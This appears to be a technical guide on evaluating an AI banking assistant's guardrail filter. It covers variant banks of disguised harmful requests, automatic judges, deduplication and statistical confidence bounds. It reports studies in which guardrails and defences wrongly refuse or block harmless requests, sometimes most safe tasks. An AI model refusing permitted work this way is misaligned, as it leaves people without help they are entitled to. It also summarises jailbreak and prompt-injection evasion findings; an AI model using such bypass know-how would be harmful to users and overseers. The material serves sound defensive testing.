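The bank can combine methods. Templates can fill in the 40 or 160 combinations, a language model can produce several wordings of each, and people can write the veiled requests and correct the translations. People's time is the scarcest resource, and they will also need some of it to check the other methods' output.

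### Checking that the meaning has survived

Automatic checks can remove the worst variants. LEST discarded text that was ungrammatical or much less natural than the original. For most types of change, it also measured how close the variant's meaning was to the original's, using a program that represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the two lists. Nearly identical texts score close to 1. Moshood and colleagues required a score of at least 0.85, but reviewers still judged that 16 of the 150 variants in the sample had lost the original's harmful intent.

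They also used a guard model, WildGuard, to remove variants that it classified as harmless. This step removed only 13 variants and caused little trouble in their study, which tested the refusals of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a guardrail test, it could be a serious mistake. If the bank screened its variants with the filter it wanted to test, it would discard the harmful messages that the filter misses. Screening with a similar guard model might discard many of the same messages.

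Checking matters most for the apparent failures. Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Three automatic judges flagged 312 cases where a model refused the original but seemed to comply with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these. In 159 cases the variant had lost the harmful intent, and many of the other answers did not really help with the request.

Judging from the sample of 150, about 89% of the variants kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 apparent failures clearly did. This is because a model that works well refuses most of the harmful variants and answers those that have become harmless, so the harmless ones are overrepresented among the apparent failures.

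Suppose the bank has 1,000 variants, of which 100 have accidentally become harmless and get through the filter, as they should. The share of genuine misses among the messages that get through depends heavily on how good the filter is:

| Filter | Genuine misses among 900 harmful variants | Harmless variants let through | Share of apparent misses that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, misses 30% | 270 | 100 | 73% |
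| Strong, misses 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

This may help explain why another study confirmed a much larger share of its failures. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions about a text. They applied 36 metamorphic relations in 561,267 test runs, and the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. They checked 937 violations by hand, and Terragni reports that about 62% were genuine errors. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

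LEST's three human reviewers agreed only moderately about which apparent failures were real. One counterexample began as a request for slurs to use against one group. The variant changed the group and reworded the request to which slurs "will be used against" it, which could be read as a question about the slurs that group faces.

The 19 confirmed failures still contradicted six of the nine claims for which a refusal was the right test and SORRY-Bench had a suitable prompt. The fixed prompts alone would have revealed none of these changes from refusal to compliance. The reviewers checked only cases that the automatic judges had flagged, so they may have missed other failures.

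For the bank, this means having people read every message that appears to get past the filter and a random sample of those it blocked. The readers should judge whether each message still asks for forbidden data before they learn whether the filter blocked it, because knowing might influence them.

### Removing near-duplicates

Variant generators tend to produce many messages that differ by only a word or two. If 500 of the bank's 1,000 variants are nearly the same sentence, a filter that detects that sentence will have a detection rate of at least 50%, even if it misses all the rest. The extra copies also add little statistical confidence.

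LEST removes near-duplicates with the Jaccard distance, the share of words that two texts do not have in common. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two texts, the distance is:

*d* = 1 − (number of words in both *A* and *B*) / (number of words in *A* or *B*)

"What is my neighbour's balance?" and "What is my neighbour's current balance?" share five of their six distinct words, so their distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. "Tell me my neighbour's balance" and the first question share three of their seven distinct words, so their distance is 4/7, or about 0.57. With a minimum distance of 0.40, the bank would drop the second wording and keep the third.

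A higher minimum leaves more varied messages but fewer of them, and may eliminate some seeds altogether, as it did in the LEST study:

| Minimum distance | Variants kept | Seeds represented, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11,081 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 1,849 | 87 |
| 0.60 | 205 | 48 |

Moshood and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.40. The bank could use the same minimum but always keep at least one variant of each seed, so that every exploit stays in the test.

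Word counts are a poor way to compare messages from different variant families. A Polish translation shares almost no words with its English original, and one misspelled keyword may change whether the filter blocks a message while barely changing the distance. The bank should compare messages only within the same family and language, and set a lower minimum distance for spelling changes. It should also record the seed and the changes behind every message it keeps, because forty variants of the daughter's message would otherwise look like forty separate exploits.

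## Scoring the tests and counting wrongly blocked requests

The bank's testers run each variant through the assistant and record whether the filter missed it, whether the model complied, and whether the forbidden result followed. Suppose 40 of 200 variants get past the filter. The assistant agrees to help with 25 of them, but in 15 of those cases the lookup fails or the assistant invents a figure, so only 10 requests return another customer's data. The filter's miss rate is 20% and the attack success rate is 5%. If the testers didn't record whether the model complied, they couldn't tell the assistant's 15 refusals from its 15 failed attempts.

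### A benchmark for household robots

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured missed requests and harmful results separately. An embodied agent is a model that controls a body, here a simulated household robot. The researchers used five attack methods to disguise 300 unsafe instructions, covering hazards such as fire and poisoning, and also gave the agent 300 safe tasks. Of the six guardrails they tested, some check the instruction, some the agent's plan, and some each action before it runs.

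The bypass rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share that end in the harmful result. The table gives averages over the five attacks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planning model. The results for Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are for the versions that read only the instruction text.

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Safe tasks blocked |
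|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.91% | – |
| AgentSpec | 79.86% | 31.56% | 3.68% |
| MADRA | 47.91% | 24.60% | 5.67% |
| RoboGuard | 92.67% | 23.70% | 3.34% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.31% | 17.69% | 2.68% |
| EMBGuard | 32.06% | 17.47% | 18.06% |
| RoboSafe | 22.54% | 15.07% | 74.92% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but blocked three quarters of the safe tasks. With GPT-4o as the planning model, its bypass rate fell to 7.24% and its hazard success rate to 5.75%, but it blocked 91% of the safe tasks.

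RoboGuard's reported hazard success rate of 23.70% is oddly low. If it intervened in only 7% of runs, it could have prevented harm in at most 7% of them, which would leave a rate of about 35%. The GPT-4o results (82.05% and 23.85%) have the same problem. RoboGuard can send a plan back for revision, and Wang and colleagues credit this with preventing harm after a missed detection. They probably counted a run as bypassed if the agent revised its plan and carried on. The bank's testers face a similar choice when a filter removes an account number from an answer but lets the rest through, and they should decide how to count such cases before the test.

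A guardrail can also intervene too late. Under one attack on the GPT-4o agent, RoboSafe had a bypass rate of 4.01% but a hazard success rate of 4.35%, so at least one run ended in harm even though the guardrail intervened. RoboSafe checks actions one at a time, and the agent may already have caused the harm in an earlier step.

The benchmark does not measure whether the model complied. When a run passes the guardrail and ends harmlessly, the agent may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. Even without a guardrail, the DeepSeek agent completed only 62% of the safe tasks, so a more capable agent might cause more harm behind the same guardrail.

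### How automatic judges go wrong

For some tasks, the simulator could check for harm by comparing the final state of objects with the harmful goal. GPT-4o judged the rest. Tests of chat assistants often use a language model as a judge, which reads each answer and labels it harmful or harmless. The bank could use such a judge to catch vague disclosures, which a search for the test account's balance would miss.

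*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well judges label the answers that altered prompts produce. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One judge picked out the answers it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. According to the published counts, people considered only 1,437 of these answers harmful, or 22%. (The text gives the percentages the wrong way round.)

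The researchers then tested four other judges on a set that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. One judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests, compared with 58% for a larger Gemma model. On some types of request, the judges were usually wrong even though they were nearly unanimous.

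These results probably understate how judges perform on a whole test, because the selection left out the plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. It also left out harmful answers that the first judge had missed. But reported attack success rates count the answers a judge flags, so the 22% is a serious reason to doubt them. An attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

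A change of style alone can mislead a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels barely changed. On the stories, the judge from HarmBench, a public test collection, missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12% on the originals. WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%, while Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before but wrongly flagged more harmless answers. Only 50 answers were harmful, so each one counts for two percentage points and the smaller changes mean little.

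The bank's variants will also change the style of the answers. When a customer asks for a letter to the landlord, the answer is a letter, and the judge may score letters less accurately than chat replies. Using the same guard model as both filter and judge would be worse still, because it could miss the same disclosure twice.

### Correcting the judge's count

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. If the judge reports 100 successes and people confirm 22% of a random sample of them, the corrected count is 22. This removes false alarms but does not add the harmful answers the judge missed.

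Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both errors with a formula from 1978. Let *p* be the share of all answers that the judge flags, *d* the share of harmful answers it flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers it flags. Then:

true share of harmful answers = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the bank's judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, and it flags 36% of the answers in the test. The true share of harmful answers is (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 10%. The uncorrected figure of 36% is 3.6 times the true share.

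The bank has to estimate *d* and *f* from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled answers, the method would give a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 22%, however many answers the judge had read. Most of this uncertainty comes from *f*, so the bank would gain more by labelling extra harmless answers than extra harmful ones.

The formula works only if *d* and *f* are right for the answers being scored. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that applying one set of error rates to both could make the better model look clearly worse. The same problem could arise when one set of error rates is applied to different variant families. The table applies the HarmBench judge's error rates from *Know Thy Judge* to two families, assuming that 20% of the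 answers in each are harmful.

| | Original style | Story style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 88% | 64% |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 22% | 14% |
| All answers that the judge flags | 35% | 24% |
| Corrected with the family's own error rates | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected with the original style's error rates | 20% | 3% |

For the stories, correcting with the borrowed error rates gives a worse estimate than not correcting. The bank should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each variant family.

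### Human labels

People should label a random sample of answers from each family, including answers that the judge considered harmless, without knowing the judge's verdicts. Checking the judge on all families combined can miss a bias against one of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a judge favours long texts. The judge's agreement with human labels is high (0.83, where 1 is perfect), yet it underrates the version of a product that writes shorter texts.

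People make mistakes too, so at least two should label part of the sample independently. Suppose two employees each read 200 answers and each mark 20 as disclosures, but only 12 of these are the same answers. They agree on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%. Most of that agreement is easy, because nearly all the answers are harmless. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *C* expected by chance:

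κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

The employees would agree on 82% of the answers by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. They probably need a clearer rule for borderline answers such as "a little over four thousand".

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz before labelling. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

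### Benign counterparts after a repair

After the bank adjusts its filter to catch the supposed daughter, the filter may start blocking real parents who mention their daughters. Testing with harmful variants can't reveal this, because the filter is supposed to block them all, so the testers also need similar requests that are harmless.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that training a language model to resist prompt injection can make it refuse many harmless requests. In the training examples, the attack often came late in the prompt. The researchers then tested models with two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time before this training and 90% of the time after one version of it, although the trained model refused the first question only 6% of the time. These results may not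 carry over to a separate filter, but a filter trained on equally narrow examples could also learn to treat text as an attack because it comes late in the prompt.

Li and colleagues also tested single words. They added a word common in attacks to a harmless prompt, then replaced it with an unrelated technical term of similar length. If only the first version leads to a refusal, the attack word probably caused it. The bank could compare "My daughter wants to open an account" with "My dentist wants to open an account".

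Several such words together can have a larger effect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of prompt injections, and 10.62% of those containing three. Llama Guard 3's rate rose from zero to 0.88%. The test sets are small, so Granite's increase amounts to about ten prompts.

### Current over-refusal results

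XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, established this kind of test for language models. One of its typical harmless prompts asks how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench is a later, much larger collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Researchers now often report results on both.

A safeguard can seem almost free of false alarms until it meets such prompts:

| Safeguard | Ordinary harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests that look harmful blocked |
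|---|---|---|
| PGuard, several versions | 3.69–5.05% | 6.12–15.35% |
| Self-Reminder | Under 1% | 20.56% |
| RPO | Under 1% | 28.33% |

The first row comes from *PGuard* (2026), whose developers tested their own guardrail on XSTest and OR-Bench. The other rows come from *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which used XSTest. Self-Reminder and RPO are defences built into the main model's instructions. Without either defence, the model refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts. The two studies also used different ordinary requests. Those in the second were science, maths and coding problems, which seldom resemble anything dangerous.

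So part of a high refusal rate may come from the main model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless request gets no answer, whichever part of the system is responsible. On 100 benign counterparts, the main model alone refused 8%, and adding a guard model raised this to 26%. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, the rates were 16% and 35%. Combining six other safeguards caused 56% of the benign counterparts to be refused, because each safeguard can block requests that the others allow.

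Some guard models do much better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.80% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

A guardrail that wrongly blocks few requests in one collection may block many in another. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the harmless prompts with typical attack words in *Safety Reconstructed*. But in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked large amounts of safe content. *TRACE* covers prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers, so the difference may come from the material or from how the researchers ran the models. The bank needs harmless counterparts based on its own exploits, regardless of public results.

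### Fewer fallbacks in Fable 5

Anthropic said its June cybersecurity repair increased false alarms but did not say by how much. It has since published figures for two later changes. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes changes to classifiers that originally blocked almost all biology questions. The company rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this led to about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model.

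The 85% figure is the reduction in all fallbacks, including justified ones. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, 950 for harmless requests and 50 for harmful ones. The 150 that remain could include all 50 harmful requests or none of them. Calculating a false positive rate would require knowing how many harmless requests Anthropic tested and how many still trigger a fallback, and it reports neither. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no detection rate.

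Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity. Part of the reduction comes from a change in the rules, which now allow users to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. So the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier is at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To measure that, Anthropic would have to test the old and new classifiers on the same requests, with labels based on the same rules.

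### When harmful requests are rare

Benign counterparts are deliberately difficult, so the bank can't use them to estimate how many ordinary customers its filter will turn away. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns against using such sets for this purpose. The bank needs a random sample of its real traffic instead.

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 950 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten of the requests it flags are harmless.

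The same filter would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. With detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F*:

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

| Base rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
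| 8% | 76,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% as a rough estimate of the share of malicious requests in real use. The share may be much lower at a bank whose customers have to log in under their own names, and the bank is unlikely to know it exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

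Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They then tested their own detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879 but would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of sessions contained attacks. Changing only the proportion of difficult harmless cases moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

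The effect of the false alarms depends on what the bank does with flagged requests. If employees spent two minutes on each of the 10,940, they would need about 365 hours. If the filter refused them, one in a hundred legitimate requests would go unanswered.

The bank could block fewer harmless requests by running the filter only where a mistake would matter. Suppose 50,000 of the million requests lead to an account lookup, and these include all 1,000 harmful ones. With the same error rates, the filter would still flag 950 harmful requests but only 490 harmless ones, and its precision would rise to 66%.

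### Moving the threshold

The bank can also change the filter's threshold. The table shows what might happen with the same million requests:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 5% | 20 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.2% | 150 | 1,998 | 30% |
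| 0.9 | 60% | 0.02% | 400 | 200 | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 100 more harmful requests and flags 7,992 more harmless ones, or about 80 for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches only 30 more and flags about 1,330 more harmless requests for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed request can do.

A vendor can therefore raise a filter's detection rate without improving the filter. Suppose a competing product detects 97% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 5%. With its threshold at 0.3, the bank's filter has the same false positive rate and detects 98%. At its usual threshold it detects 95%, so comparing only the detection rates would make the competing product look better.

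The robot benchmark has an example of this difficulty. Llama Guard 3 Vision checked plans that the agent made with GPT-4o, using either text alone or text and a camera image. Adding the image raised the bypass rate from 44% to 66%, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a weaker safety signal. But it also cut the share of safe tasks blocked from 22% to 12%. The image may have made the guardrail worse at recognising danger, or just less likely to flag any plan. A fair comparison would set both versions to block the same share of safe tasks.

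Sometimes one option is better on both measures, so no adjustment is necessary. When Llama Guard checked the text of the instruction instead of the plan, its bypass rate was 40% and it blocked fewer than 3% of the safe tasks.

To compare filters fairly, the bank should first decide what false positive rate it can accept, say 0.2%. It then sets each filter's threshold to produce that rate on one sample of ordinary requests, and runs the variants without changing the threshold. It can use a separate sample of ordinary requests to check that the rate still holds. If a filter returns only a verdict, the testers may have to adjust its instructions instead, and may not match the rates exactly.

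## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the bank's filter flags all 300 harmful variants in a test. This proves little if the developers trained the filter on similar messages. Even if they did not, 300 variants of a few seeds can amount to far fewer independent tests, and an attacker may use a method the test didn't cover.

### Keeping the test separate from development

Developers usually set aside some of their data for testing, and the simplest way is to choose it at random. Suppose the bank has 50 variants of each of 20 seeds, including the daughter's message. If it trains the filter on a random 800 of these 1,000 variants and tests it on the other 200, about 40 of the daughter's variants end up in the training data and 10 in the test. The filter can then pass by recognising her message. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a filter for tool calls, avoids this by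 grouping prompts that are near-copies and holding out whole groups for testing.

Holding out a whole dataset is stricter. For example, the bank might test the filter on messages from an outside firm and train it on none of that firm's messages. But the filter may still have seen the same variant families in data from other sources. To hold out a family such as translations, the developers keep every translation, whatever its source, out of training and tuning. The final test on translations then shows how the filter handles a kind of change it was never trained on.

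### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the choice of split matters. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers that score a prompt using a language model's internal signals. About 105,000 prompts came from 18 public datasets, and 47% of them were malicious.

Fomin first split the prompts randomly into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing one. With signals from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. When a harmless prompt was paired with a malicious one, the harmless prompt therefore scored higher in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

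The loss varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy on new prompts from a source used in training | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

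The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

One possible cause is that the classifiers learned to recognise the datasets. Another classifier, using the same signals, could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18) were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to give the right label. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

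### Existing guardrails on the same prompts

Fomin also ran existing guardrails on this collection, including Prompt Guard 2 (Meta's small classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks) and Llama 3.1 8B, used as a judge with instructions to look for attacks. The indirect injections come in emails, tables or code, and the agent attacks come in tool results.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Judge | Fomin's classifier |
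|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests detected | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
| Indirect injections detected | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Agent attacks detected | – | – | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The existing guardrails detected only 7% to 37% of the indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard could not process the agent attacks because they cannot take tool descriptions as input. Testing a guardrail on a single category of attack can be misleading. For example, a bank that tested Llama Guard only on direct requests would expect it to catch nearly everything.

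The judge's 7% depends heavily on its instructions. In a smaller test with four versions of those instructions, the judge detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the version that detected 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. Fomin's classifier did better on hidden instructions partly because it flagged more of everything. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts and detected 53% of indirect injections. The classifier's success against agent attacks also depended on the underlying model, and it detected none of them with signals from the small Qwen 3.5 2B.

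### Leaving out a whole family

Fomin then held out entire categories of attack. Accuracy on direct harmful requests was 71% when only one dataset was missing from training, but 45% when the whole category was. The two datasets in this category, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble each other, so training on one helps with the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than leaving out one dataset. The datasets within these categories may differ so much that training on one helps little with another.

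Some defences work very well against attack families missing from their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence built into the main model. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, compared with 96.6% after training on three attack families.

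These results show that a filter can learn something that carries over to other attacks. But the four families of extraction attacks all had the same goal, and may have had much else in common. How much a held-out family differs from the training attacks depends on how the testers grouped them. If the bank holds out Polish translations but trains the filter on Czech ones, a good result is little evidence that the filter will catch letters with hidden instructions.

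### Fixing the threshold in advance

A test result is still biased if the testers use the test cases to choose the threshold, even when those cases were kept out of training. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, points out that choosing a threshold on the same harmless cases used for scoring favours the detector, because an operator has to choose the threshold beforehand. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) choose one threshold on held-out data and use it for all 16 of their public benchmarks.

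*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows that a fixed threshold can do very badly on new kinds of attack. Biswas set the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset. With the thresholds unchanged, miss rates on other collections ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors had a blind spot for hidden instructions that redirect a model without containing anything harmful, such as an order to answer in another language.

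The attacks that got through had average scores of about 0.01 or less, on a scale where 1 means certainly an attack. An operator who sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have sent almost none of these. Yet many of the missed injections worked when Biswas tried them on two language models.

### No misses in *n* tests

Even a test that took no part in development may be too small. Suppose that the bank draws its test messages independently and at random from some large population of harmful messages, and that the filter misses a share *p* of that population. The chance of *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

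(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%. If the filter missed more than 1% of the population, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero. One miss in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact method for such cases, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to harmful answers.

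*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same calculation to assess eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 cases. The table gives the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every case.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

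AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass it more often than not. Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research lab, argues that public suites are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

### Variants of the same seed

The rule of three, 3/*n*, holds only when the tests are independent. If the filter flags one rewording of the daughter's message, it will probably flag the next one too, so the second test adds less information.

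The usual correction is the design effect, which statisticians developed for surveys that question several people in the same household or town. Let *m* be the number of variants per seed and *r* the correlation between the results of variants of the same seed. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines this correlation as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, here the seeds. It is 0 if variants of one seed are no more alike in their results than variants of different seeds, and 1 if the filter catches either all the variants of a seed or none. Then:

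design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

effective sample size = *n* / design effect

With 1,000 variants of 20 seeds, *m* is 50. If *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 variants are equivalent to about 64 independent tests. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 3/64, or about 4.7%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent tests.

More variants of the same seeds would hardly help. More seeds would help a great deal:

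| Seeds | Variants per seed | Total variants | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 66 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 1.1% |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The bank can't estimate it from a clean result, because all the outcomes are the same, so it would need results from an earlier test with some misses. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a similar correlation of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. But that task has little to do with guardrails, and the bank's correlation could be higher or lower.

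The 4.7% is also approximate. Kaur warns that the effective sample size is a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each seed has its own miss rate and the rates vary smoothly. For the bank's 20 seeds and a correlation of 0.3, that model gives a bound of about 1.9%. A different pattern with the same correlation gives 4.7% again. Suppose the filter misses a third of the variants for 14% of all possible seeds, and none for the rest. The average miss rate is then 4.7%, and the bank still has a 5% chance of choosing 20 seeds that all come from the group with no misses.

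*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide mainly for biomedical research, advises treating the number of independent groups as the main sample size when the correlation is unknown. The bank would then report that it tested 20 exploits. Even if the filter blocked every variant of all 20, up to about 14% of comparable exploits could have a variant that gets through.

The effective sample size of a dataset also depends on what is being estimated. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The bank should therefore recalculate the effective sample size for each rate it reports.

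### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
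| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The bank's 300 clean tests are consistent with a miss rate of up to 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of success if the main model complied with every request the filter missed. To keep that chance below 5%, the miss rate would have to be no more than about 0.05%, and the bank would need roughly 5,800 clean independent tests to support a claim that it was that low.

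Real attempts are seldom independent. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of chance in jailbreak tests, gives each request its own success rate and treats repeated attempts at the same request as independent given that rate. Suppose one disguise in 100 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one disguise at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding. If she picks a new disguise at random each time, her chance is 63% again. In CAISI's tests, the success rate after 25 attempts was also well below what we would expect if attempts were independent.

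Repeating the same message is unlikely to help an attacker get past a filter that gives the same text the same score every time, but it can work against the main model, whose answers vary. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that sending unchanged requests many times seemed to succeed for 100% of them when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, and for 50% when a language model judged the answers. Even the lower figure shows that one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer to the same request.

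Testers therefore have to state whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reports a test where 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't tell how often a user who sent such a prompt once would get a harmful answer.

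### Testers who adapt

Human testers learn from each refusal, so their prompts are not independent either. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if the tester sends 100 prompts. A second trial requires a different tester who starts without knowing what the first one found.

If five testers each spend a week on the bank's assistant and all fail to get past its guardrails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such week-long attempt succeeds is 45%.

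A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the tester would probably have broken a weak filter. Suppose the bank thinks its filter is equally likely to be weak or strong. One tester succeeds against 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones. If she fails, the chance that the filter is weak falls from 50% to 10%:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

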